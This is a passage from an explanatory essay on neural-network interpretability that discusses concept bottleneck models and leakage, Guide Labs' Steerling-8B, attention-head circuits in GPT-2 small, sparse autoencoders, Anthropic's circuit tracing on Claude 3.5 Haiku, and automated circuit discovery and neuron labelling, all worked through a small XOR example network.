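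*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* cites three studies from 2021 to 2025 as showing that bottlenecks leak. A concept may also depend on the wrong parts of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) checked this with post-hoc methods and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This would be a serious problem, because a model might predict "black wings" from some other feature of the same species. But methods that trace a value back to the input can mislead, as many heat maps have, so the result is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the wings and measured the concept would be.

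*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* distinguishes causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness, which requires a value's name to describe what the value contains. The leaking network is causally faithful, because its formula gives the exact effect of every change to c1, but it is not semantically faithful, because c1 contains more than "at least one is on". A user would expect both kinds from the phrase "faithful by design", but a bottleneck guarantees only causal faithfulness.

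### Preventing leakage

The best remedy is to add the missing concept, if someone knows what it is. With x3 as a third concept, the answer part can compute ReLU(c1 − c2 − x3), which is right for every input and uses no hidden information.

Another remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the answer part receives it. This removes the difference between 1.0 and 0.9, but then the network can get at most six of the eight inputs right. Independent training also helps, because an answer part trained only on exact values can't learn to extract extra information from a value like 0.9. Both remedies can reduce accuracy, because the network needed the leaked information. Leakage may also explain the joint bottleneck's better score on birds. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the answers, which is also how leakage arises.

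Some designers instead route the missing information around the concepts through a side channel. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes such hybrid models, in which the answer part receives both the named concepts and some unnamed values. The unnamed values can carry x3, so c1 no longer has to. But they can also carry c2, or even the whole answer, and then changing c2 by hand might have no effect. For this reason, Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel makes it impossible to change one concept cleanly.

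CB-LLM, a 2025 design for language models, uses adversarial training to try to keep the concepts out of the side channel. Broadly, one network is trained to predict the concepts from the side channel, while the main network is trained to make those predictions fail. The result depends on how good the predictor is, since a weak one may miss information that the part of the model producing the answer can still use.

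Concept embedding models represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single number. According to Gao and colleagues, this captures shades of meaning and so improves accuracy. The extra numbers also leave more room for information unrelated to the concept's name, so these models are a poor choice for anyone mainly worried about leakage.

### The dispute about accuracy

The claim that readable networks perform worse has some historical support. Earlier concept bottlenecks for recognising faces and animals did not use neural networks trained end to end, and such networks soon outperformed them. Roy and colleagues argue more generally that the representations a network needs to perform well often conflict with those that would help to explain it. Gao and colleagues similarly describe an "alignment tax" on networks that must use human concepts.

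However, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 against assuming that an accurate model must be opaque. Gao and colleagues cite her when they write that a model can be both accurate and interpretable. The example network supports her to some extent. A bottleneck that allowed only a count and a straight-line function got at most six of the eight inputs right, while one with c1 and c2 gets all eight, so the lost accuracy came from a poor choice of structure.

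Good concepts can even improve accuracy when data are limited. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which all the relationships are linear. There, the input has d numbers, the model has k concepts, and the concepts and the target both contain noise. They compared how far each model's error exceeds the unavoidable minimum when the training set is very large:

```
excess error with bottleneck         (k/d) * target noise + concept noise
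-------------------------------  <=  ------------------------------------
excess error without                     target noise + concept noise
```

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, a target noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1 (both measured as variances), the right-hand side is 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.1. The bottleneck model therefore has at most a tenth of the other model's excess error, because it only has to learn how ten concepts affect the target, while the other model has to learn the effect of a thousand inputs from noisier data. The formula assumes that the concepts contain everything about the input that matters for the target. That may be roughly true for knee grades, which doctors define using these very concepts, but it is less likely for birds and very unlikely for language.

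So whether there is a trade-off depends on the task. It is a mistake to assume one where experts have already worked out which quantities matter, as seems to be common in medicine. Koh and colleagues mention a 2018 system by De Fauw and others that used a concept bottleneck to diagnose retinal diseases. Where no complete list of concepts exists, the designer has to choose between lower accuracy, leakage and a side channel.

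### Structure without concept labels

Designers can also restrict the form of a network's calculations without labelling any concepts. A generalised additive model gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

```
F(x)  =  f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f3(x3)
```

Neural versions of additive models use a small network for each input's function. A lender could plot the function for income and see exactly how each income level affects the score. But in an additive model, switching x1 on has the same effect whatever x2 is, so no additive model can compute XOR. Adding functions of pairs of inputs fixes this, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, as it does with interaction scores for attribution.

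Another approach is to train a network to use few connections. In the example network, x3 connects to h3 with a weight of 1, although h3 has no effect on the output. A penalty on non-zero weights would remove that connection and leave a smaller network to understand. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, apply this idea to language models. Gao and colleagues note that strong pressure towards sparsity can make training harder and may reduce what a network can compute. Sparsity also doesn't label the remaining parts, so somebody still has to find out what they do.

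Codebook features, a method from 2024, build each hidden state from a limited set of learned patterns. Many of these patterns are recognisable, and nobody has to label concepts beforehand. However, Gao and colleagues point out that the published results cover only fairly small language models and few tasks.

A designer can also specify the steps of a calculation and train the network to follow them. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2021, copies an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another. It then trains the network to give the output that the specified steps would give after the same replacement. For example, copying c2 from the run on (1, 1, 0) into the run on (1, 0, 0) should change the output from 1 to 0. The method requires a correct account of the steps in advance, which few people have for anything as complicated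 as language.

### A language model with 33,732 concepts

The hardest test of this approach so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training). Guide Labs, the company that built it, describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. All the results below are the company's own.

Nobody could label enough text by hand for such a model, so Guide Labs automated the labelling. It used a language model to attach about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages, grouped similar tags, and had a language model name the groups. After removing duplicates, it had 33,732 concepts, ranging from mathematical topics to tones of voice. It then used a smaller network to label about 11 billion passages with these concepts.

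To check that the concepts meant something to people, Guide Labs showed nine annotators the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. The annotators recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a further test on 34 concepts, people rated the machine's names 3.98 on a five-point scale, against 3.50 for names that other annotators had written. The names are therefore good on average, but some concepts are probably unclear whatever they are called. The labels on passages were less accurate than the names. A language model rated the labels' relevance to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

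Steerling-8B fills in masked words within blocks of text, whereas most language models write from left to right. Just before the output, a concept module splits the model's internal state into parts that add up exactly. The score for each possible word is therefore also a sum:

```
score of a word  =  named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder
```

The unnamed concepts are 101,196 further patterns that the model learns for itself, and the remainder is what the other two parts do not capture. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, which keeps the list short enough to read. A user can find out exactly how much a concept such as "Mediterranean cuisine" added to the score of a particular word. As in the knee model, only the last step is explained exactly. The large network that decides which concepts are present remains unexplained, and Guide Labs does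 not claim otherwise.

The model uses the side channel formed by the two extra parts. Guide Labs adds up the sizes of all three contributions, ignoring their signs, and reports the share that comes from concepts. This was 87.6% before the model learned to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards, so between a tenth and an eighth of the prediction bypasses the concepts. But the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a prediction could score 100% without using any named concepts. The figures therefore don't show how much of the model's behaviour a person could read. Guide Labs tried leaving out the remainder, but kept it because performance suffered too much without it.

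The company also tried to limit leakage. For much of the training, it replaced some predicted concepts with their labels, so that the rest of the model learned to rely on the intended values. It also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts. The measured overlap still rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions. The measure detects only linear relationships, so it could miss some overlap.

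### What the concepts cost Steerling

The concept module accounts for about 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B. It would account for about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters outside the module, because the number of concepts stays the same while the rest of the model shrinks. Guide Labs expects the share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

Guide Labs measured the module's effect on performance by training small models with and without it and comparing how their losses fell as computation increased. The company concludes that the module shifts the scaling exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and does not impose a growing penalty. An exponent sets how fast the loss falls, so a shift in it means the gap between the models changes with size. In these fits, the models with concepts improve faster, so the gap shrinks. Guide Labs cautions that this is partly an artefact,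 since the smallest models have far too many concepts for their size. The largest of these models with concepts also used about 250 times less computation than Steerling-8B. The comparison is good evidence against a penalty that grows quickly, but it can't establish how much the module would reduce the performance of the most capable models.

On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. From these averages, the company claims that its model is within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but finished almost 16 points behind OLMo 2 7B. The version that follows instructions was further behind similar models, averaging 33.6% on six tests, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five such models. Those models had more training, so the scores can't be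 used to tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts. A copy of Steerling-8B trained on the same data without the concept module would have been a better comparison.

Changing a concept inside the network should also change the output to match. Guide Labs tested this by adding a concept's pattern to the model's internal state and having a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. After the main phase of training, this conveyed the concept better than naming and describing it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but text quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs added them. The model's training had not included such changes, so the company trained it to respond to them, and the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for text quality. The duck-finding agent also needed special training before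 it used its own reports.

### Verdict on structured networks

The 2022 verdict on grounding holds up well when experts choose and label the concepts. A radiologist, for example, knows what a bone spur is without any training in machine learning. With automatic labels, grounding varies from concept to concept and needs testing on people, as Guide Labs did on a small scale. Leakage weakens grounding even when the labels are good, because users may understand a concept's name but not the extra information encoded in its value.

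The verdict on faithfulness was too favourable. Bottlenecks have an advantage over attribution because the concepts lie on the path to the output, and anyone can test them by changing them. But the concepts explain the output completely only if no other information reaches it, either through a side channel or hidden in the concepts. Anyone relying on a bottleneck should check that correcting the concepts improves the answers, and that information outside the concepts, such as an applicant's sex, doesn't affect the output when the concepts stay the same.

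Building in structure still interferes with the network more than the other approaches do. Somebody has to plan the structure and train the network to use it, and the result may be less accurate. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* lists several methods for converting an ordinary trained network into a bottleneck model, which avoids training a new network from scratch but still changes the network people use. The loss of accuracy can be zero for well-understood tasks. Judging by Steerling-8B, it may be tolerable for language, although that is one model from one company.

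Scalability has changed most since 2022. Roy and colleagues thought the approach would work only where enough expert knowledge or labelled data existed. Language models can now label over a trillion tokens of text, so human labour no longer limits the approach, though label quality might.

Flexibility has improved much less. If a network's concepts are about knees, users can't get an explanation in terms of the patient's history, and adding a concept means labelling data and training again. Guide Labs also fixed its concepts before training, and mostly chose ones that describe a passage's topic. The 33,732 concepts may not help a user who wants to know whether Steerling-8B followed a particular line of reasoning or planned a sentence before writing it.

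## Reverse-engineering a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for meaning in a network's internal values after training, whereas the designer of a bottleneck decides beforehand what some of those values will mean. Roy and colleagues wrote that mechanistic interpretability could, in the best case, uncover faithful descriptions of the processes that cause a network's behaviour. But they thought that the results were very difficult to ground, and that researchers had little freedom to choose the form of those results because the method keeps to the network's internal representations.

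### The procedure

A typical study has five steps:

1. Pick a behaviour that is narrow enough to score, such as completing one kind of sentence.
2. Choose the units of the explanation. They may be neurons (hidden units), attention heads (larger parts of a language model) or features that a second network has learned to pick out.
3. Find the units that affect the behaviour. Together with their connections, they form a circuit.
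4. State what each unit in the circuit does.
5. Test the statement by changing the units and checking whether the output changes as it should.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) groups these steps into decomposition, description and validation. It warns that the later steps can't make up for badly chosen units, because even perfect descriptions of those units won't add up to an explanation of the whole.

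The simplest way to find the units that matter is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution. Setting h2 to 0 at (1, 1, 1), which raised the example network's output from 0 to 2, was a zero ablation. The choice of 0 is arbitrary, as it is for attribution baselines. Mean ablation instead replaces the unit's value with its average over some set of inputs. h2 averages 1/4 over the eight inputs, so mean ablation at (1, 1, 1) gives an output of 2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1.5.

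*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that mean ablation is less likely to create activations that never occur in normal use. It also explains that if two units do the same job, removing only one changes little, so testing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the value it had when the network ran on another input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, the result shows whether the unit carries information about that difference. Patching can also test what a unit represents.

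### Two explanations for the same outputs

Here are two explanations of the example network:

- **Counting:** h1 counts how many of x1 and x2 are on, h2 detects that both are on, and the output is the count minus twice h2.
- **Yes or no:** h1 detects that at least one of x1 and x2 is on, h2 detects that both are on, and the output is 1 if at least one is on but not both.

Both explanations give the right output for all eight inputs. They disagree only about h1. The count is 1 at (1, 0, 1) and 2 at (1, 1, 1), but "at least one is on" is true of both. We can therefore separate the explanations by running the network on (1, 1, 1) and replacing h1 with its value from (1, 0, 1):

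```
h1, patched from (1,0,1)      =  1
h2, unchanged at (1,1,1)      =  1
output                        =  1 - 2*1  =  -1

counting predicts             1 - 2  =  -1
yes or no predicts            0
```

The counting explanation is right about this network. The yes-or-no explanation would fit the bottleneck version, which computed c1 − c2 from the concepts "at least one is on" and "both are on". In that network c1 is 1 for both inputs, so patching it leaves the output at 0. As with the example network and its earlier rival, we can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation fits which network.

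Gauderis and colleagues call agreement about outputs behavioural faithfulness, and agreement about the internal steps explanatory faithfulness. Mechanistic interpretability aims for explanatory faithfulness. But the patch put the network in a state that no input produces, since h1 is never 1 when h2 is 1, so the patch shows only how the network would combine these values if they occurred together.

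### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives each word a number called a logit, from which it computes the word's probability. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

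GPT-2 small keeps a list of numbers for each word of the text. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of ordinary hidden units, called an MLP, which processes each word separately. For each word, every head divides its attention among the words before it. Kadem and Zheng recount a 2019 study in which very different shares of attention led to the same predictions, so these shares may not explain a prediction, though people once read them as explanations. Wang and colleagues therefore needed interventions to show which heads mattered.

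For ablation, they replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. To trace the circuit, they used path patching, which changes what a head sends along some routes and leaves its other routes alone. They started with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. This led them to 26 heads in seven classes:

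| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | at the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Previous token heads | copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | use that copied information to detect the repeated "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
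| Negative name mover heads | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | take over when the name mover heads are missing |

In plain words, the circuit finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these descriptions separately. To check that name mover heads copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For name mover heads, that name was among the five most promoted words over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name mover heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They had less evidence for other parts, and they left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

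The backup heads surprised the researchers. When they removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads started doing the same job. An ablation can therefore reveal a mechanism that isn't active in the intact network. The researchers suspect that the backup heads come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups.

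### Scoring the circuit

Wang and colleagues scored the whole circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful in their sense if it does the task about as well as the full model when they ablate everything else. It is complete if this remains true after they remove the same heads from both. It is minimal if every head in it matters. With F for the average logit difference and K for a set of heads from the circuit, the first two scores are:

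```
faithfulness gap     =  | F(model) - F(circuit) |
incompleteness of K  =  | F(model without K) - F(circuit without K) |
```

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. But a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete. If a network had two identical mechanisms and could use either, a circuit containing just one of them would have no gap.

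The completeness test should catch such omissions. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, the full circuit behaved much like the model, while the simpler circuit did not. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The two figures of 87% measure different things.) These sets mixed heads from several classes, and they couldn't explain them. The circuit explains the intact model well, but it can't reliably predict what the model would do after arbitrary sets of heads are removed.

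Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. If the model discards names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary in the middle, the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but it is still a successful prediction about new inputs.

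The explanation covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. So the circuit leaves out something necessary in those MLPs. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### From heads to features

Attention heads are large, and each does many unrelated jobs in different kinds of text. Single neurons are smaller, but they also often respond to a mixture of concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. If so, neither heads nor neurons are the right units of analysis.

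A sparse autoencoder tries to find better ones. It is a small network that describes a layer's activations in terms of features and then rebuilds the activations from that description. Its training reduces the rebuilding error while keeping most features at 0 for any given input. For the example network, a good sparse autoencoder would be:

```
a1 = ReLU(h1 - 2*h2)      "exactly one of x1 and x2 is on"
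a2 = ReLU(h2)             "both are on"
a3 = ReLU(h3)             "x3 is on"
```

rebuilt:  h1 = a1 + 2*a2      h2 = a2      h3 = a3
```

The rebuilt activations are exactly right for all eight inputs. The unit h1 is active when one or both of x1 and x2 are on, but a1 and a2 are never active together, so each feature stands for one situation. This example has as many features as units, while a real sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than units. Most of the autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) had 64 features for every number in the layer, with 32 active at a time.

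In terms of the features, the output is h1 − 2·h2 = (a1 + 2·a2) − 2·a2 = a1, so the network seems to detect whether exactly one input is on and output the answer. This is easier to read than the counting explanation, but it leaves out the subtraction that produces the answer, because the sparse autoencoder did it while computing a1. New units can make an explanation simpler by moving part of the computation into the tool that finds them.

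### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Finding features in one layer doesn't show how they interact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for studying these interactions. Researchers at Anthropic developed it and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

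Replacing the MLPs with these features creates a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. On prompts that a smaller 18-layer model got right without being very confident, its best replacement chose the same next token only half the time. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add corrections for the remaining errors and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original. The adjusted replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

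They draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of a link is the activation of the node it starts from, multiplied by the weight to the node it leads to. In the example network at (1, 1, 1), the links to the output would be:

```
from h1:   2 * 1     =   2
from h2:   1 * (-2)  =  -2
from h3:   1 * 0     =   0
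total                =   0
```

A real graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A program removes those with little influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed several calculations running in parallel. Some features used only the last digits, and computed that a 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5. Others used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate the sum at around 92. Near the end, the model combined the two results to get 95. Ameisen and colleagues could check what these features respond to on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which is nearly as good as the table of eight rows.

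They then intervened in the original model by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit calculation broke down, but the estimate of the size hardly changed. The model answered 98, which has the right first digit. Suppressing the features for 9 instead gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer (9 + 9 = 18), but it would have made the second answer 92 (6 + 6 = 12). The interventions support the claim that the model handles last digits and sizes separately, but the explanation isn't precise enough to predict the wrong answers.

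### What the replacement model leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't explain why the model attended to particular words. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model selected that word because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The indirect-object circuit consists almost entirely of such attention steps, so this method would miss most of what Wang and colleagues found.

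The corrections are another gap, because they influence other nodes but nothing in the graph explains them. When odd spelling disguised a request for malware, almost every node on the disguised words was a correction, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain an invented answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but they won't find those features in the graph unless they already suspect them.

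Finally, the replacement can reach the same results by different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in both. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their tests of individual explanations were lenient, because they usually changed whole groups of features, chose the layers where the change had the most effect, and mainly checked whether the results moved in the right direction. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

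Other groups have used the method on other models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies it to Google's Gemma-2-2B, again with frozen attention. *ADAG* (2026) cites studies that found very similar circuits in Claude Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Both models first retrieve the state and then its capital. Agreement between separately trained models is some evidence that the method finds real mechanisms, though studies that use the same method could also make the same errors.

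### Several mechanisms for one network

Even a perfect score in these tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

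They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for units that matched its steps. One algorithm checked that at least one of the inputs A and B was on, but not both. The other checked whether A was on without B, or B without A. Both algorithms passed patching tests perfectly, at 159 different placements in the same network.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

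Some of this variety is probably harmless. In the example network, h1 and h2 form a perfect circuit, and so do h1, h2 and h3, because h3 does nothing. A test of minimality would rule out the larger one. A network may also contain two copies of a mechanism, as GPT-2 small does with its name mover and backup heads. In that case, a full explanation should include both.

The tests can also be too lenient. Méloux and colleagues considered only explanations in which every value is 0 or 1. Suppose we treat the example network's output the same way, counting anything above 0.5 as 1 and everything else as 0. The patched output of −1 then counts as 0, as the yes-or-no explanation predicted. Both explanations now pass every possible exchange of h1 or h2 between inputs, because only the exact values showed that h1 was counting.

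Even with exact values, the result depends on which units we patch. The difference h1 − h2 is 1 whenever at least one of x1 and x2 is on, and 0 otherwise. If we patch this difference from (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 1) and leave h2 unchanged, h1 stays at 2 and the output stays at 0. So the example network does represent "at least one is on", but across two units. The failed test refuted the yes-or-no explanation only as an account of h1.

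Researchers who work on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, have a partial answer to this. In their view, an explanation should account for all the states of the network, not just pass patching tests on the units it mentions, and anyone who leaves a part out should show that it has no causal role. Méloux and colleagues think this stricter standard could help, since current patching tests implement only some of it. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

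Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and don't have to choose between them, because both make identical predictions. A developer who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use any explanation that works. But uniqueness matters to someone asking whether a network really uses an applicant's sex, if one valid explanation includes that step and another doesn't. Nobody has shown that networks as large as language models have this problem to the same degree, but they reasonably reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should explain why.

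### Putting the parts into words

The 2022 criticism was that explanations limited to a network's own units are hard to ground and have a fixed form. This causes little trouble in the example network, because h1 and h2 have short descriptions, but it causes more in large networks. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that was useful for explaining a prompt about Michael Jordan but responded more strongly to the word "synergy". They also took twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the model's features were more specific than the idea of saying "during". They had to group features by hand to get an explanation at the level they wanted.

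Some results are easy for an outsider to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku handles medical cases. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses one of these cases, in which a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe abdominal pain. Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. After an intervention, it instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the other diagnosis it had considered. A doctor could follow and criticise an explanation in terms of symptoms and diagnoses.

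Language models can now write such labels. A model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. To score the description, a model uses it to predict which words in other passages activate the feature. This partly answers the objection about grounding, since the labels are in ordinary language and people don't have to write them.

However, a good score doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The scores did measure something, since they fell to nearly the level of guessing in a control where each word's representation was fresh noise. The random copies probably scored well because even a random network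 preserves some of the structure of its input. If a feature is active only on the word "Tuesday", then "the word Tuesday" is a correct label even if the network has learned nothing.

The features themselves became less tied to particular words in the later layers of the trained models, but usually stayed tied to one or a few in the random copies. So the labels may still be useful, but their average score is a poor reason to believe that the features matter.

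Labels based on passages also describe when a feature is active, not what it does next. Even people can mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was for any sum ending in 5, and noticed the error only when they examined all the sums. *ADAG* tries to cover effects as well by generating separate descriptions of what activates a group of features and what the group contributes to the output. These descriptions are closer to an explanation, but each still needs to be tested with an intervention.

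Automatic labels change the words of an explanation, but it is still a set of parts and the connections between them. Researchers can choose the form of an explanation more freely if they start with an algorithm in their own terms and search for it in the network, as Méloux and colleagues did. For example, a doctor could propose the steps of a diagnosis, and someone could test whether a network follows them. But the more freedom researchers have in matching their steps to the network's units, the easier it is to find a match for the wrong algorithm.

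### Verdict on faithfulness, grounding and flexibility

Mechanistic interpretability has a better claim to faithfulness than attribution because its explanations make testable predictions about a network's internal steps. This claim is strongest for limited statements, such as "these heads copy the name in sentences of this kind". It is weaker for a whole circuit, and weaker still for a graph of a replacement model, where frozen attention and unexplained corrections may hide the step that matters. Reports should therefore state which units the researchers chose, what they left out, and how closely the effects of their interventions matched the predictions.

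The 2022 judgment on grounding was right about raw neurons, but it is now too harsh for features, many of which have plain meanings. Users still need evidence that a label describes the feature's role, not just the words that accompany it. The judgment on flexibility has held up better. Researchers can choose the units and the level of detail, but the explanation is always a mechanism, which someone has to turn into a sentence that a patient or loan applicant could use.

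## The labour of reverse-engineering and its automation

Roy and colleagues also objected in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability does not scale, because researchers spent many hours explaining a handful of neurons or circuits in a single network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the early work largely manual in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, calls the search for one mechanism "slow and painstaking".

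Reverse-engineering a network means finding the parts that matter for a behaviour, naming them, checking the names, and joining the parts into an account of the whole. Programs now do most of the finding and naming and some of the checking, but joining the parts still takes a lot of human time.

### Finding the parts

Wang and colleagues traced their 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small by deciding at each stage what to test next. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a program that automates this search. It treats the network as a set of links between parts and works backwards from the output, testing one link at a time. It replaces the value passing along the link with the value from a reference input, and permanently deletes the link if the output hardly changes.

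For the example network at (1, 1, 1), with (0, 0, 0) as the reference, the first three tests are:

```
h3 to y:   h3 = 0 instead of 1    y stays at 0          delete
h2 to y:   h2 = 0 instead of 1    y goes from 0 to 2    keep
h1 to y:   h1 = 0 instead of 2    y goes from 0 to -2   keep
```

The program then keeps the links from x1 and x2 to h1 and h2, and deletes the one from x3 to h3 because it no longer leads anywhere. Six of the eight links remain, and finding them took no insight. In GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to study how the model ends a span of years with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 links, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

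A person still has to choose the behaviour, the reference input and how small a change the program should ignore. If the reference is (1, 0, 0), x1 is on in both inputs, so the program deletes both of x1's links and returns a circuit without x1. Attribution baselines cause the same problem. Testing links one at a time can also miss backup mechanisms.

When researchers want features instead of heads or neurons, they mainly need computation. If a layer passes on d numbers for each token and a sparse autoencoder has 64 features for each of those numbers, the autoencoder has about 2 × 64 × d² = 128d² weights. A typical language model layer has about 12d², so the autoencoder is about ten times as large as the layer it describes. Google DeepMind estimated that Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, took about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of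 the models it covers.

Researchers can share trained sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists them for many open models, so a newcomer can often download one. Newcomers may also not need one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues also built a program that traces circuits through the neurons.

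### Naming the parts and checking the names

GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, has 307,200 neurons, too many to label by hand. In 2023 OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to label each one. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its label, and the label's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of 1%, had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

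A score of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that a label is right. In the example network, h1 counts how many of x1 and x2 are on, so the label "at least one is on" is wrong. Someone using it would guess 1 whenever the true value is 1 or 2, but over the eight inputs these guesses would still have a correlation of 0.82 with the true values. The label "x3 is on" for h3 would score a perfect 1, though h3 has no effect on the output.

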